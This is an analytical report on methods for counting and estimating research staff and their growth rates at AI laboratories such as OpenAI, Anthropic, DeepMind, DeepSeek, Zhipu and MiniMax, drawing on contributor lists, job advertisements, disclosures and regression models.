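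The study's weak point is how it matches names to profiles. The American employers and institutions it finds for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel cell manufacturer and a drug company. It classes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as someone who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although his publicly known career has been in China. OpenAlex has probably merged different people with the same name, an error that also affects LinkedIn counts. Such mergers add publications and foreign employers to an author's record, which would make DeepSeek's staff look more experienced and more mobile than they are. The average of 61 publications per author also suggests that records were merged.

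These errors don't affect the number of contributors or their roles, which come from DeepSeek's own reports. The study is therefore more reliable on staff numbers, which were not its main subject, than on careers.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update that adds reports from December 2025 and April 2026. The pool grew from 223 authors to 356, even though the update used a stricter rule for including people. The pool counts everyone ever named, so it can't shrink when people leave, and its growth rate is not that of staff. As a rough calculation, if all 199 people on the R1 list had stayed and DeepSeek had added the 133 new names, its named staff would have grown to 332 in 15 months, or by 0.41 log points a year (1.5x). Departures would lower this rate, and newcomers excluded by the stricter rule would raise it.

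According to the update, the Key Team still has 31 members, who now appear on all seven reports. Requiring more reports can only shrink the team, so the same 31 people should have appeared on both new reports. But the update gives the team's earlier median as roughly 700 citations, while the original study gave 501, so either the membership or the data must have changed. DeepSeek also credits former staff, so appearing on a report doesn't prove current employment.

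### Moonshot, Qwen and Seed

No dated staff count of similar quality is available for Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, or for Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed teams. As with Google and Meta, a figure for "AI staff" at Alibaba or ByteDance might include people working on cloud services, advertising or recommendations.

All three groups publish technical reports with named contributors, so the method used for DeepSeek could give a lower limit for each. It would work less well if the reports did not label roles consistently and mark former staff. A Qwen or Seed report may also list people from elsewhere in the parent company, and a specialized report may name only a small part of the team, as DeepSeek's coding report did.

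For now, an analyst should record these groups as missing. Leaving them out of a sum of Chinese research staff counts them as zero, and adding them later creates false growth. If a series covers 2,000 people and an analyst adds a team of 500 in the year its size first becomes known, the total rises by 0.22 log points even though nobody has been hired.

### Comparison with the American laboratories

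The Chinese figures differ in reliability as much as in size.

| Group | Date | Count | Who is included | How firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu | December 31, 2025 | 1,094 | Permanent employees | Company disclosure |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | 385 | All employees | Prospectus, through a press account |
| MiniMax | September 2025 | About 284 | Research and development, probably with product engineers | Calculated from a rounded percentage |
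| MiniMax | June 30, 2026 | 568 | Full-time employees | Company disclosure |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | 150 to 178 | Research and engineering | Estimate from a contributor list |
| Moonshot, Qwen, Seed | | Unknown | | No firm count |

Zhipu and MiniMax are independent companies that employ their own sales and administrative staff, so their total headcounts are reasonably comparable with Anthropic's. If Anthropic grew steadily between its disclosed counts, it had about 2,530 employees at the end of 2025, 2.3 times as many as Zhipu. It had about five times as many as MiniMax in September 2025 and, because it was growing faster, seven times as many in June 2026.

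DeepSeek's research and engineering staff are most comparable to technical staff at American laboratories. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024. If 61% of them were technical, the higher of the two shares in its employment study, Anthropic had about 570 technical staff, between three and four times DeepSeek's research and engineering staff. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are poor comparisons for any of these companies because their parent companies provide many of their support staff.

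Contributor lists should not be used to compare the sizes of laboratories, because they cover different shares of each company's staff. OpenAI's o1 report has 265 authors and DeepSeek's R1 report has about 199. OpenAI had about 1,750 employees in December 2024, based on interpolation between headcounts reported in the press, so its list covered only about 15% of the company. DeepSeek's V3 list, which includes annotators and compliance staff, was an attempt to credit a much larger part of the organization.

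Comparing the companies by spending gives yet another ratio. Excluding share awards, MiniMax's staff cost about $163,000 per person at an annual rate in the first half of 2026, roughly a third of the $510,000 at Anthropic in the following quarter. A measure of research effort that weights people by pay would count three MiniMax employees as about one Anthropic employee. Some of the difference may reflect experience or skill, but much of it is probably because salaries are lower in Shanghai than in San Francisco.

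## Separating researchers from engineers, product and operations staff

Even with an exact headcount, analysts need to know what share of employees are researchers. In a laboratory with 5,000 employees, a research share of 20% means 1,000 researchers and 40% means 2,000, a gap as wide as the one between Revelio's count and the press figures for OpenAI. Among the companies covered so far, only MiniMax discloses anything close to a research share, and its 74% probably includes product engineers. For the others, a common method, and the easiest, is to assume that the share never changes. Analysts can also classify job titles, read organization charts, count the names on technical reports or study job advertisements.

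### Titles, charts and author lists

To classify titles, an analyst needs a list of employees with their job titles, usually from profile data, and a rule that sorts each title into research or something else. The rule will make mistakes in both directions. Let s be the true research share, a the proportion of researchers the rule recognizes, and b the proportion of other staff it mislabels as researchers. The share it finds is

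p = a·s + b·(1 − s)

and solving for s gives

s = (p − b)/(a − b)

Suppose the rule labels 30% of the staff as researchers. If it recognizes 70% of the real researchers and mislabels 10% of everyone else, the true share is 33%. If it recognizes 80% and mislabels 15%, the true share is 23%. To measure these two rates, the analyst has to check a sample of employees against papers, talks or personal websites. Researchers who publish are the easiest to check and probably have the clearest titles, so the sample will tend to overstate how many researchers the rule recognizes, which makes the estimated research share too low.

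Job titles can't be used to separate researchers from engineers at a company where every technical employee is a "member of technical staff," because counting everyone with that title includes all the engineers and excluding them leaves hardly anyone. Titles may also be losing some of their meaning. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the company's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers found that engineers were becoming more "full-stack," or able to do tasks outside their usual expertise.

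An organization chart groups people by team, which helps when job titles are vague. But if the chart names only managers, the analyst has to guess how many people each one manages. With forty research managers, the estimate is 240 researchers if each manages six people and 480 if each manages twelve. Some teams also do several kinds of work. For example, Denain and Hutcheson describe a team at Anthropic that builds environments in which models practice new skills and also manages relationships with vendors.

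Contributor lists work best when a laboratory credits nearly everyone and labels their roles, as DeepSeek did in its V3 report. Calculating the research share of staff also requires a total headcount from about the same date. DeepSeek's list gives a usable count of research and engineering staff, but there is no reliable total headcount to divide it by. The press reports OpenAI's total headcount, but the company's o1 report names only a small part of its staff.

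### Five hard cases

Some employees are hard to classify even for someone who knows what they do. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a Georgetown University research center, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems." That definition includes a lot of engineering. The table compares it with what an analyst would probably conclude from titles, charts and author lists.

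| Employee | Job title | Organization chart | Author list | CSET's definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research engineer | Research | Usually research | Usually named | Usually included |
| Training-infrastructure engineer | Engineering | Infrastructure | Often named | Included if the work improves models |
| Product engineer who also runs post-training | Engineering | Product | Often named | Partly included |
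| Safety researcher | Research | Research or safety | Sometimes named | Depends on the project |
| Data contractor | Missing, or wrongly listed as staff | Missing | Rarely named | Possibly included, but not an employee |

Research engineers are usually easy to classify. However, one of the OpenAI job advertisements that Denain and Hutcheson found was for a research engineer to get models running directly on a portable consumer device. That is product development, although methods for fitting a model onto a small device might also make larger models cheaper to run.

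Infrastructure engineers affect the total most because there are so many of them. The count should include those who make training cheaper but not those who keep the service running for paying customers, though both groups may have the same job titles.

Post-training is the stage after a model's initial training, when the laboratory uses examples and feedback to shape the model's behavior. A product engineer who spends two days a week on post-training is doing research part-time, but a headcount can only include or exclude the whole person. Fifty such engineers provide as much research labor as 20 full-time researchers, but a count by job title omits this labor.

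Comparisons of research share between companies depend on whether each company employs its data labelers or uses contractors. Denain and Hutcheson found 27 open roles in human data work at xAI, and no dedicated human labeling roles at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. They infer that xAI prefers to keep this work in-house, while the others tend to outsource it or recruit less visibly. If the invented laboratory hired 500 labelers as employees, its research share would fall from 25% to 17% without any change in its research.

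### What the job advertisements contain

The laboratories sort their job advertisements into departments. In Denain and Hutcheson's study, which Epoch AI published on March 24, 2026, the largest category is "go-to-market," which covers sales and related jobs. Within it, Denain and Hutcheson separate technical jobs that help customers adopt AI, such as solutions architects and "forward deployed engineers," who install and adapt the product for a customer.

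| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Customer adoption only, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Customer adoption only, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |
| Custom chips, March 2026 | None | 3% |

The study also covers Google DeepMind and xAI, but gives no research or sales percentage for either. It lists nine robotics roles at DeepMind and notes that Google's existing sales organization distributes its models.

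Without the adoption roles, go-to-market falls to 20% of openings at Anthropic and 11% at OpenAI. Many people in these roles have engineering titles, so an analyst who classifies by title might count them as technical staff, while one who uses the company's departments would count them as sales.

A second count of job advertisements gives quite different results. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article probably from around the turn of 2026, used Anthropic's coding agent to sort the openings at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Research made up 36% of the openings at DeepMind and go-to-market 6%, while go-to-market made up about 40% at Anthropic and OpenAI.

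Denain and Hutcheson found that the go-to-market share was rising at both companies, so a fall from 40% to around 30% within a few months is unlikely. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what the categories include. The newsletter's category includes marketing and partnerships as well as sales and deployment engineers.

The gap is even wider for research. The newsletter found seven research openings at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson's 21 chip roles were 3% of OpenAI's listings, which implies about 700 listings. The 7% in research would then be about 49 roles. OpenAI may have posted many new research roles between the two counts, or the newsletter's narrow list of research departments may have missed some. The newsletter also reports that DeepMind was the only laboratory hiring for hardware and chips, yet it predicts that OpenAI would reveal a consumer device because OpenAI was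 hiring camera engineers. It must have counted those engineers in another category.

Both counts are snapshots, which overrepresent jobs that take a long time to fill. Suppose a laboratory has 20 research roles and 80 other roles open on a given day. If the research roles take 120 days to fill and the others take 40, and the laboratory opens a similar role whenever it fills one, it hires about 61 researchers and 730 other people in a year. Researchers are then about 8% of hires, although research roles are 20% of those advertised.

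Epoch AI now keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings in Frontier Lab Hiring, last updated on November 25, 2026. An analyst can use the daily records to see when each posting appears and disappears, and to correct for slow hiring. But the archive can't show how many people a company hired through a posting, and some postings stay up permanently because the company is always hiring for that job.

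### From advertisements to a research share

Advertisements describe the people a laboratory wants to add. To turn them into a research share, the analyst needs a starting headcount H, a starting share s, the number of additional staff N, and the share q of those additional staff who are researchers. The new share is

(s·H + q·N)/(H + N)

If a laboratory with 2,000 employees, half of them researchers, hires another 2,000 people, of whom 200 are researchers, its headcount doubles but its research staff grows by only a fifth. Researchers then make up 1,200 of its 4,000 employees, or 30%.

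OpenAI's plan to grow from about 4,500 employees in March 2026 to 8,000 by the end of the year is a more realistic case. If 7% of the additional 3,500 were researchers, matching their share of the advertisements, OpenAI would gain 245. A research share of 25% in March would then fall to 17%, and a share of 40% would fall to 26%. Nobody outside the company knows the starting share, but hiring in these proportions would raise it only if it were below 7%.

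The calculation counts each advertisement as one hire, but Denain and Hutcheson warn that a single advertisement may produce ten hires or none. In the example with 2,000 employees, if research is still 10% of the advertisements but each research advertisement produces three times as many hires as the others, researchers are 25% of the hires and their final share is 38%. If each produces only a third as many, the final share is 27%. Generic listings such as "Research Engineer" seem more likely than most to produce several hires, so the higher figure may be closer.

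Laboratories also hire without advertising. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* mentions internal moves, staff gained by buying companies, and jobs filled through private contacts. Mark Zuckerberg's personal recruiting of researchers for Meta is an extreme example of hiring through private contacts. Advertisements therefore probably understate research hiring more than sales hiring.

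Departures lower the share of researchers if the people leaving are mostly researchers. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers grows from 2,000 to 4,000 staff while 400 people leave. It has to hire 2,400 people, and if 10% of them are researchers, it gains 240. If 200 of the people who left were researchers, the laboratory ends up with 1,040, or 26% of its staff. If 300 were, it ends up with 940, fewer than before its staff doubled.

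These losses differ between companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the venture capital firm SignalFire found engineers more likely to leave OpenAI and DeepMind for Anthropic than to move the other way. Some of OpenAI's research openings may therefore be for replacements, which would not add to the total.

At Anthropic, the disclosed headcounts make it possible to work backward to the mix of past hires. If s1 and s2 are the shares at headcounts H1 and H2, the share among the staff added in between is

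q = (s2·H2 − s1·H1)/(H2 − H1)

凤凰网 reports that technical staff made up 61% of the workforce and later 56%, but gives no exact dates. If those shares apply to the disclosed headcounts of 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, technical staff accounted for about 55% of the net increase in staff. The technical share fell, but the number of technical jobs rose, as 腾讯科技 also reports.

The advertisements give a rough estimate of Anthropic's research share. If 12% of the 4,360 people added since the end of 2024 were researchers, Anthropic added about 520. It already had some researchers at that date, but no more than its 570 or so technical staff. The total would be between 520 and 1,090, or 10% to 21% of headcount. If each research advertisement led to twice as many hires as each of the others, the range rises to between 18% and 28%.

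These ranges are more likely to be too low than too high. The 12% comes from March 2026, when go-to-market roles made up 31% of openings, up from 17% a year earlier, so research may well have had a larger share in 2025. But Anthropic's current research share also depends heavily on recent hiring. If the median employee has been there for about nine months, as Paul Kedrosky estimates in EconoTimes, about half the current staff joined in that time.

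### Safety staff as a small test

Safety staff are a useful test of these methods because the group is small enough to examine role by role. The newsletter found that OpenAI had an alignment team, which works on making models behave as intended, but was advertising no jobs on it. An analyst who inferred staff from advertisements would conclude that OpenAI had no alignment researchers. The newsletter also found three openings at Anthropic in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but a team of almost any size could have three openings.

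The choice of categories also changes who counts as safety staff. The newsletter puts alignment and interpretability under research, but combines AI safety with security engineering and "trust and safety" (dealing with abusive users). It notes that OpenAI's openings in that category were for traditional security, so a count of the category would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was hiring for AI safety.

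Anthropic also hires specialists who fit none of the usual categories. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes experts in sensitive fields who help strengthen the defenses of models and test whether they would give out dangerous information. Their job titles name the specific harm they work on, which helps recruiters find the right candidates, but an analyst can learn little from the titles about whether the job is research. The advertised salaries, in the mid to upper $200,000s, don't make this clear either.

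Suppose a laboratory has 40 alignment and interpretability researchers, 25 engineers who build safeguards, 15 subject experts and 20 security engineers. The newsletter's categories would put 40 of these 100 people in research. An analyst counting everyone who works on AI safety would also include the safeguard engineers and subject experts, but not the security engineers, for a total of 80. CSET's definition would count only those whose work also makes models more capable, perhaps ten people who improve how models learn from human feedback.

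All 40 researchers belong in a count of a laboratory's research staff. The ten are the better match for an estimate of how efficiency responds to research effort, because the other 30 do little to reduce the cost of training. Removing 30 people from a total of 250 researchers lowers it by 12%, but changes the growth rate only if the number of safety staff grows at a different rate from the rest.

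A company's use of computing power can't replace a count of its researchers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so safety research's share of computing power doesn't directly represent the total effort spent on it.

### Assuming a constant share

Analysts who have only headcounts often assume that the research share stays constant, and the resulting error can be large over several years.

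Suppose a laboratory grows from 1,000 employees to 5,000 in two years while its research share falls from 60% to 40%. Headcount grows 2.2x a year (the square root of 5), while research staff grows 1.8x a year, from 600 to 2,000. An analyst who assumed the share was still 60% would estimate 3,000 researchers, 50% too many. The share can fall this much without the laboratory neglecting research, since 1,400 of the 4,000 employees it added, or 35%, were researchers.

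Even an imperfect count by title would help. A rule that correctly labels 70% of researchers and mislabels 10% of other staff as researchers would count 460 people as researchers at the start and 1,700 at the end, for growth of 1.9x a year. This estimate still slightly overstates growth because the number of mislabeled salespeople rises with the sales force.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses PitchBook headcounts, which include all employees. Whitfill and Wu state that their results are unbiased if the ratio of research to operations staff stays constant. The data cover OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022, DeepMind from 2014 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These years add up to 25 observations, but the main regressions use 27.

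To see why, let K be a laboratory's computing power for research, R its number of researchers, w their wage and r the price of computing power. A laboratory that minimizes its costs chooses K and R so that

ln(K/R) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the laboratory uses σ% more computing power per researcher. Above 1, chips and researchers are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements, so a shortage of chips limits what additional researchers can achieve.

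Whitfill and Wu observe the headcount H instead of R. Since R = s·H, the equation in terms of headcount is

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant + ln(s)

If the research share, s, never changes, ln(s) is part of the constant. It moves every point on the graph up or down by the same distance and leaves the slope, σ, unchanged. The regressions also include firm fixed effects, which give each laboratory its own constant. A research share of 70% at DeepMind and 25% at OpenAI would therefore not bias the estimate of σ, as long as neither share changes over time.

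If researchers' share of employees, s, fell over the period of the panel, the estimated elasticity is too low. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so w/r rose. With s falling, computing power per employee rose more slowly than computing power per researcher. The estimate equals the true σ plus the slope of ln(s) against ln(w/r), which is negative when s falls as w/r rises.

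Suppose w/r triples while researchers' share of the invented laboratory's employees falls from 60% to 40%, and the true elasticity is 1.2. Computing power per researcher rises by 1.2 × ln(3), or 1.32 log points. The falling share subtracts 0.41, so computing power per employee rises by only 0.91. Dividing by ln(3) gives an estimated elasticity of 0.83. The analyst would conclude that chips and researchers are complements when they are substitutes.

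The wages that Whitfill and Wu calculate from staff costs (for DeepMind until 2023 and OpenAI until 2018) are averages for all employees. If researchers cost $600,000 each and everyone else $300,000, average pay falls from $480,000 to $420,000 when researchers' share of staff drops from 60% to 40%, even if no one's pay changes. This makes w/r appear to rise more slowly, which offsets part of the first error and brings the estimated elasticity to 0.95.

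For the other years and companies, they estimate the pay of mid-level research scientists from job postings, salary websites and news reports. OpenAI's wage series therefore switches from the average employee's pay to the typical scientist's pay after 2018. A firm fixed effect doesn't correct for this switch, because it removes only differences that last for the whole period.

Headcount matters even more in their second model, which measures computing power by the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run and adds training compute as a control variable. Because Whitfill and Wu lack data on research compute, they set it to a third of training compute for every laboratory and year. The logarithm of training compute is then on both sides of the equation, apart from a constant, so the regression in effect estimates how headcount changes with w/r at a given level of training compute.

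The second model's estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, although in theory the elasticity can't be negative. A falling research share could explain this, because headcount would then grow faster than the number of researchers. But if the share fell mainly as companies scaled up, the control for training compute would absorb much of this effect. The standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is also compatible with an elasticity of zero.

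The robustness checks give some idea of how serious the problem is. DeepMind probably had the steadiest research share, since Google sold its products, and the first model gives an elasticity of 2.30 for DeepMind alone, compared with 2.58 for all four laboratories. If falling shares at the other laboratories had lowered the combined estimate a lot, DeepMind's should be higher. For the years from 2020, when OpenAI built up its business, the estimate is 1.49. A falling research share would lower the estimate, but the standard error is 0.67, so the difference could easily be chance. Calculating chip prices differently lowers the estimate from above 1 to 0.89, so the research share is probably not the weakest part of the data.

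### Counting hours instead of people

Many of the hard cases would disappear if analysts knew how employees spent their time, and Anthropic has collected some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measures for the public to follow, including how much AI research and development AI itself performs. To calculate this, IT之家 reports, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of work.

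Claude, Anthropic's AI model, investigated how staff carried out each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

For estimating research staff, the list of tasks is more useful than the 26% figure. An analyst who knew how many hours each group of employees spent on each of the 378 kinds of work could add up the hours and ignore titles. At the invented laboratory of 1,000 people, the calculation might look like this.

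| Group | People | Time spent on model research | Full-time equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research scientists | 120 | 85% | 102 |
| Research engineers | 130 | 80% | 104 |
| Infrastructure engineers | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| Product engineers | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Total | 600 | | 301 |

The total of 301 is between the 250 people with research jobs and the 400 people counted when infrastructure engineers are included. It would also reflect changes that a headcount misses. If product engineers began spending 20% of their time on model research, the laboratory would gain the equivalent of 20 researchers without hiring anyone.

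Calculating a percentage of work requires a weight for each category, most naturally staff time. Counting tasks is a poor substitute because fixing a broken script and designing a new training method would each count as one task. Even weighted by time, the list would show only how labor is divided within model research, not how many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do such work or for how many hours. Anthropic could publish those totals without revealing what any team is working on.

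Other researchers have called for similar data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to capital instead of labor. Epoch AI has proposed a standard task list for AI research, modeled on O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. If several laboratories used the same list, analysts could compare research labor at OpenAI and DeepMind without having to decide whether a "member of technical staff" is a researcher.

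Hours would still need careful interpretation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's technical staff spent 16% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and that in an April 2026 survey 20% of respondents said their job had changed from doing tasks to managing several copies of Claude. An hour spent supervising agents may produce more research than an hour of writing code did in 2024, or it may go mostly to reading the agents' output. Records from Slack and internal documents also omit work that nobody writes down, such as thinking about which experiment to run next.

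## How fast research staff has grown

Most published growth rates for laboratory staff are for total headcount, which analysts use as a stand-in for research staff. The rates used in estimates of the return to research are nearly identical, at 2.3x or 2.4x a year. Rates for single laboratories vary much more, from 1.3x for DeepMind's researchers and engineers to 3x for all of Anthropic's employees.

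Many of these figures come from two sources. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* is the September 2025 collection, mostly of vendor estimates, whose recent figures for OpenAI were about twice those in press reports.

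| Source | Laboratory and period | Group counted | Data | Log points per year | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI since November 2022 | All staff | OpenAI staff counts | 0.85 | 2.3x |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI laboratories since ChatGPT | All staff | Epoch AI's database | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| Davidson and colleagues | Software research | Researchers | Inferred from the model's calibration | 0.74 | 2.1x |
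| Tadepalli | Frontier laboratories since late 2022 | All staff | Average of the first two rows | 0.86 (0.64 to 1.15) | 2.4x (1.9x to 3.2x) |
| Tadepalli | The whole AI sector | Research and engineering staff | No source given | 0.21 | 1.2x |
| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | OpenAI since 2015 | All staff | Mostly vendors | 0.69 | 2.0x |
| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | Anthropic, whole history | All staff | Mostly vendors | 0.88 | 2.4x |
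| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | DeepMind, whole history | All staff | One main source, plus press | 0.34 | 1.4x |
| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | OpenAI, whole history | All staff | Epoch AI's database | 0.53 | 1.7x |
| *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* | Anthropic, whole history | All staff | Epoch AI's database | 1.10 | 3.0x |
| Zeki, through Nolan | Google DeepMind | Research and engineering staff | Public information on individuals | 0.24 | 1.3x |

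Davidson and colleagues' figure of 140% growth a year is a factor of 2.4. It is easy to confuse with DeepMind's factor of 1.4, which is growth of only 40% a year.

Epoch AI's *AI companies* is a database of counts, so any growth rate credited to it has to be calculated from them. The press counts for OpenAI since November 2023 imply growth of 2.1x a year, and those for Anthropic since the start of 2023, extended with its filing, imply 3.0x. "Two to three times a year" therefore fairly describes recent growth at these two companies, but not growth over OpenAI's whole history or at Google DeepMind at any time since the merger.

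### Three estimates from one set of reports

Tadepalli's baseline of 0.86 is the average of two other estimates, so it does not independently confirm them. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.85, published by Epoch AI, uses OpenAI's staff counts. Davidson and colleagues' estimate uses Epoch AI's database, which covers OpenAI and other laboratories. Few journalists have reported a headcount for OpenAI, so both estimates almost certainly rely on the same few reports.

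The two estimates come from identical counts, so their close agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Averaging two independent estimates, each with a standard error of 0.10 log points, would reduce the error to about 0.07, but averaging two estimates from identical counts does not reduce it. If the OpenAI headcount were 15% too high at the end of a period of two and three quarter years, it would add 0.05 to Ho and Whitfill's rate. It would also raise Davidson and colleagues' rate, and it would raise Tadepalli's by an amount between the other two increases.

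Ho and Whitfill also give a slower figure in their article's notes, where they write that AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff each year, a growth rate of less than 0.69 log points per year. Tadepalli cites both figures and uses the faster one.

The vendor figures are closer to being an independent source, though vendors may also draw on news reports. They don't differ from the press figures in a consistent direction. They show faster growth than the trend in Epoch AI's counts for OpenAI, but slower growth for Anthropic (2.4x against 3.0x). Anthropic's filing, which is independent of both, gives 2.7x since the end of 2024. The vendors' headcount for Anthropic was also reasonable. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* put the company at about 2,300 employees in September 2025, which is about 15% above the 2,000 calculated from revenue per employee and within that calculation's margin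 of error.

Some apparent data points provide no information about staff growth. For example, a recent growth rate calculated from Epoch AI's chart of revenue per employee would only reproduce the extrapolation built into the chart.

### Start dates, end dates and small numbers

The choice of start date makes the largest difference for OpenAI. The tax returns and press reports give these rates:

| From | To | Log points per year | Growth factor |
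| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2016 (52) | End of 2018 (113) | 0.39 | 1.5x |
| End of 2018 (113) | February 2023 (375) | 0.29 | 1.3x |
| February 2023 (375) | November 2023 (770) | 0.96 | 2.6x |
| November 2023 (770) | March 2026 (4,500) | 0.76 | 2.1x |
| February 2023 (375) | March 2026 (4,500) | 0.80 | 2.2x |
| End of 2016 (52) | March 2026 (4,500) | 0.48 | 1.6x |

Growth sped up sharply around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For the same final count, measuring from that date gives a growth rate more than 50% higher than measuring from 2016. The later start is reasonable if the efficiency figure in the numerator also starts in 2022. If that figure covers a decade, the ratio compares ten years of progress with the three fastest years of hiring.

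Ho and Whitfill's data ended in 2025. Adding the March 2026 count of 4,500 lowers OpenAI's growth rate since early 2023 from their 0.85 to 0.80, but this small drop may not be real. If the count was already three months old when the Financial Times printed it, the rate is 0.87.

The growth rate implied by OpenAI's hiring plan also depends on the date of the starting headcount. *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times report, says the company plans to add about 3,500 people "this year." If OpenAI had 4,500 employees on the day of the report, the plan implies growth of 0.74 log points a year, or 2.1x, in line with the recent past. If it had 4,500 in January, the plan implies 0.58 log points, or 1.8x, which would be a clear slowdown.

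Small early counts make growth rates unreliable because an error of a few people is a large percentage. The Information reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023. Had the true number been 95, growth to 300 that year would have been 1.15 log points instead of 1.26. Missing ten people in the count of 5,300 for September 2026 would change a one-year growth rate by 0.002 log points. A startup's first years also show growth that a large company could hardly repeat. Anthropic grew 3.5x in 2023 by adding 215 people. Growing 3.5x from 5,300 would require more than 13,000 hires in a year.

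*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* extends the trends in Epoch AI's data to 2033, an extrapolation it calls reckless. Anthropic would then have 9.4 million employees, more than the American technology industry has now.

### One laboratory or several

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have usable counts for the period from April 2023, when Google merged its AI groups, to March 2025. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic in this table are interpolated between dated counts.

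| Laboratory | April 2023 | March 2025 | Log points per year | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 440 | 2,100 | 0.82 | 2.3x |
| Anthropic | 120 | 1,160 | 1.19 | 3.3x |
| Google DeepMind | 2,500 | 5,600 | 0.42 | 1.5x |
| All three together | 3,060 | 8,860 | 0.56 | 1.7x |

The simple average of the three labs' growth rates is 0.81 log points a year, or 2.2x. The combined workforce grew by 0.56 log points a year, or 1.7x. The simple average gives Anthropic's 120 people the same weight as Google DeepMind's 2,500, who made up more than four fifths of the total at the start. OpenAI and Anthropic together grew by 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5x.

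Even 0.56 is probably too high, because Google moved other teams into DeepMind during these two years. If DeepMind had hired at the 27% a year that Zeki reports, and the transferred staff had counted as frontier staff from the start, the three laboratories together would have grown by 0.40 log points a year, or 1.5x.

Adding a laboratory partway through a series distorts measured growth more than any choice of average does. For example, a series might include only OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2023, because nobody has yet reported a count for Google DeepMind, and all three by March 2025. Its total would rise from 560 to 8,860, or 4.2x a year. Calculating growth only over the laboratories present at both dates gives 2.5x a year, and the new laboratory is then included from its second observation. An analyst who sums whatever Epoch AI's growing database contains each year will make this error.

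The combined figure best matches a numerator that measures efficiency across the frontier, because a method discovered at one laboratory tends to reach the others through papers, products and departing staff. However, it counts DeepMind's biologists and roboticists. If those groups grew more slowly than the language model teams, the staff relevant to language models grew faster than 0.56. An analyst studying OpenAI alone should use OpenAI's staff and, as the numerator, OpenAI's own efficiency progress, which nobody outside the company can measure well.

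The choice of laboratory also affects the estimate for computing power, the other large input. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. With two thirds of the weight on computing power, as Ho and Whitfill assume, research effort grew by about 0.99 log points a year at OpenAI and 1.25 at Anthropic. Their efficiency growth of 1.1 gives a return of 1.12 using OpenAI's inputs and 0.88 using Anthropic's. Neither number is precise, because compute spending includes the cost of serving customers. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI for both inputs, which was sensible given the data they had, but their result compares one company's inputs with progress made by many companies.

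### Researchers who change laboratories

When Anthropic hires an engineer from OpenAI, Anthropic's headcount rises by one, but the frontier workforce stays the same until OpenAI hires a replacement from outside the frontier laboratories. The growth of a laboratory that recruits heavily from its rivals therefore overstates the growth of the frontier workforce.

If a laboratory doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 people in a year, it grows by 0.69 log points. Suppose 300 of the new people come from rivals, which started with 4,000 staff between them and don't replace those who leave. The frontier as a whole then grows from 5,000 to 5,700 people, or by 0.13 log points. If the rivals fill the 300 vacancies from universities, the frontier reaches 6,000.

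Moves between laboratories don't change the total number of staff, but they can change a simple average of the laboratories' growth rates. If a hundred people leave a laboratory of 4,000 for one of 1,000, the first shrinks by 0.025 log points and the second grows by 0.095, which raises the average by 0.035. Recent moves have mostly been toward a smaller, faster-growing laboratory, so this effect has probably also made simple averages too high.

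The evidence on these moves comes from an analysis by the venture capital firm SignalFire. *#2 AI Labs* quotes the analysis and gives the share of employees still at each company at the end of their second year. If people are equally likely to leave at any time, a share of R after two years corresponds to a yearly departure rate of −ln(R)/2.

| Company | Still there after two years | Departures, log points per year |
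| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 0.11 |
| DeepMind | 78% | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 0.20 |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 0.22 |

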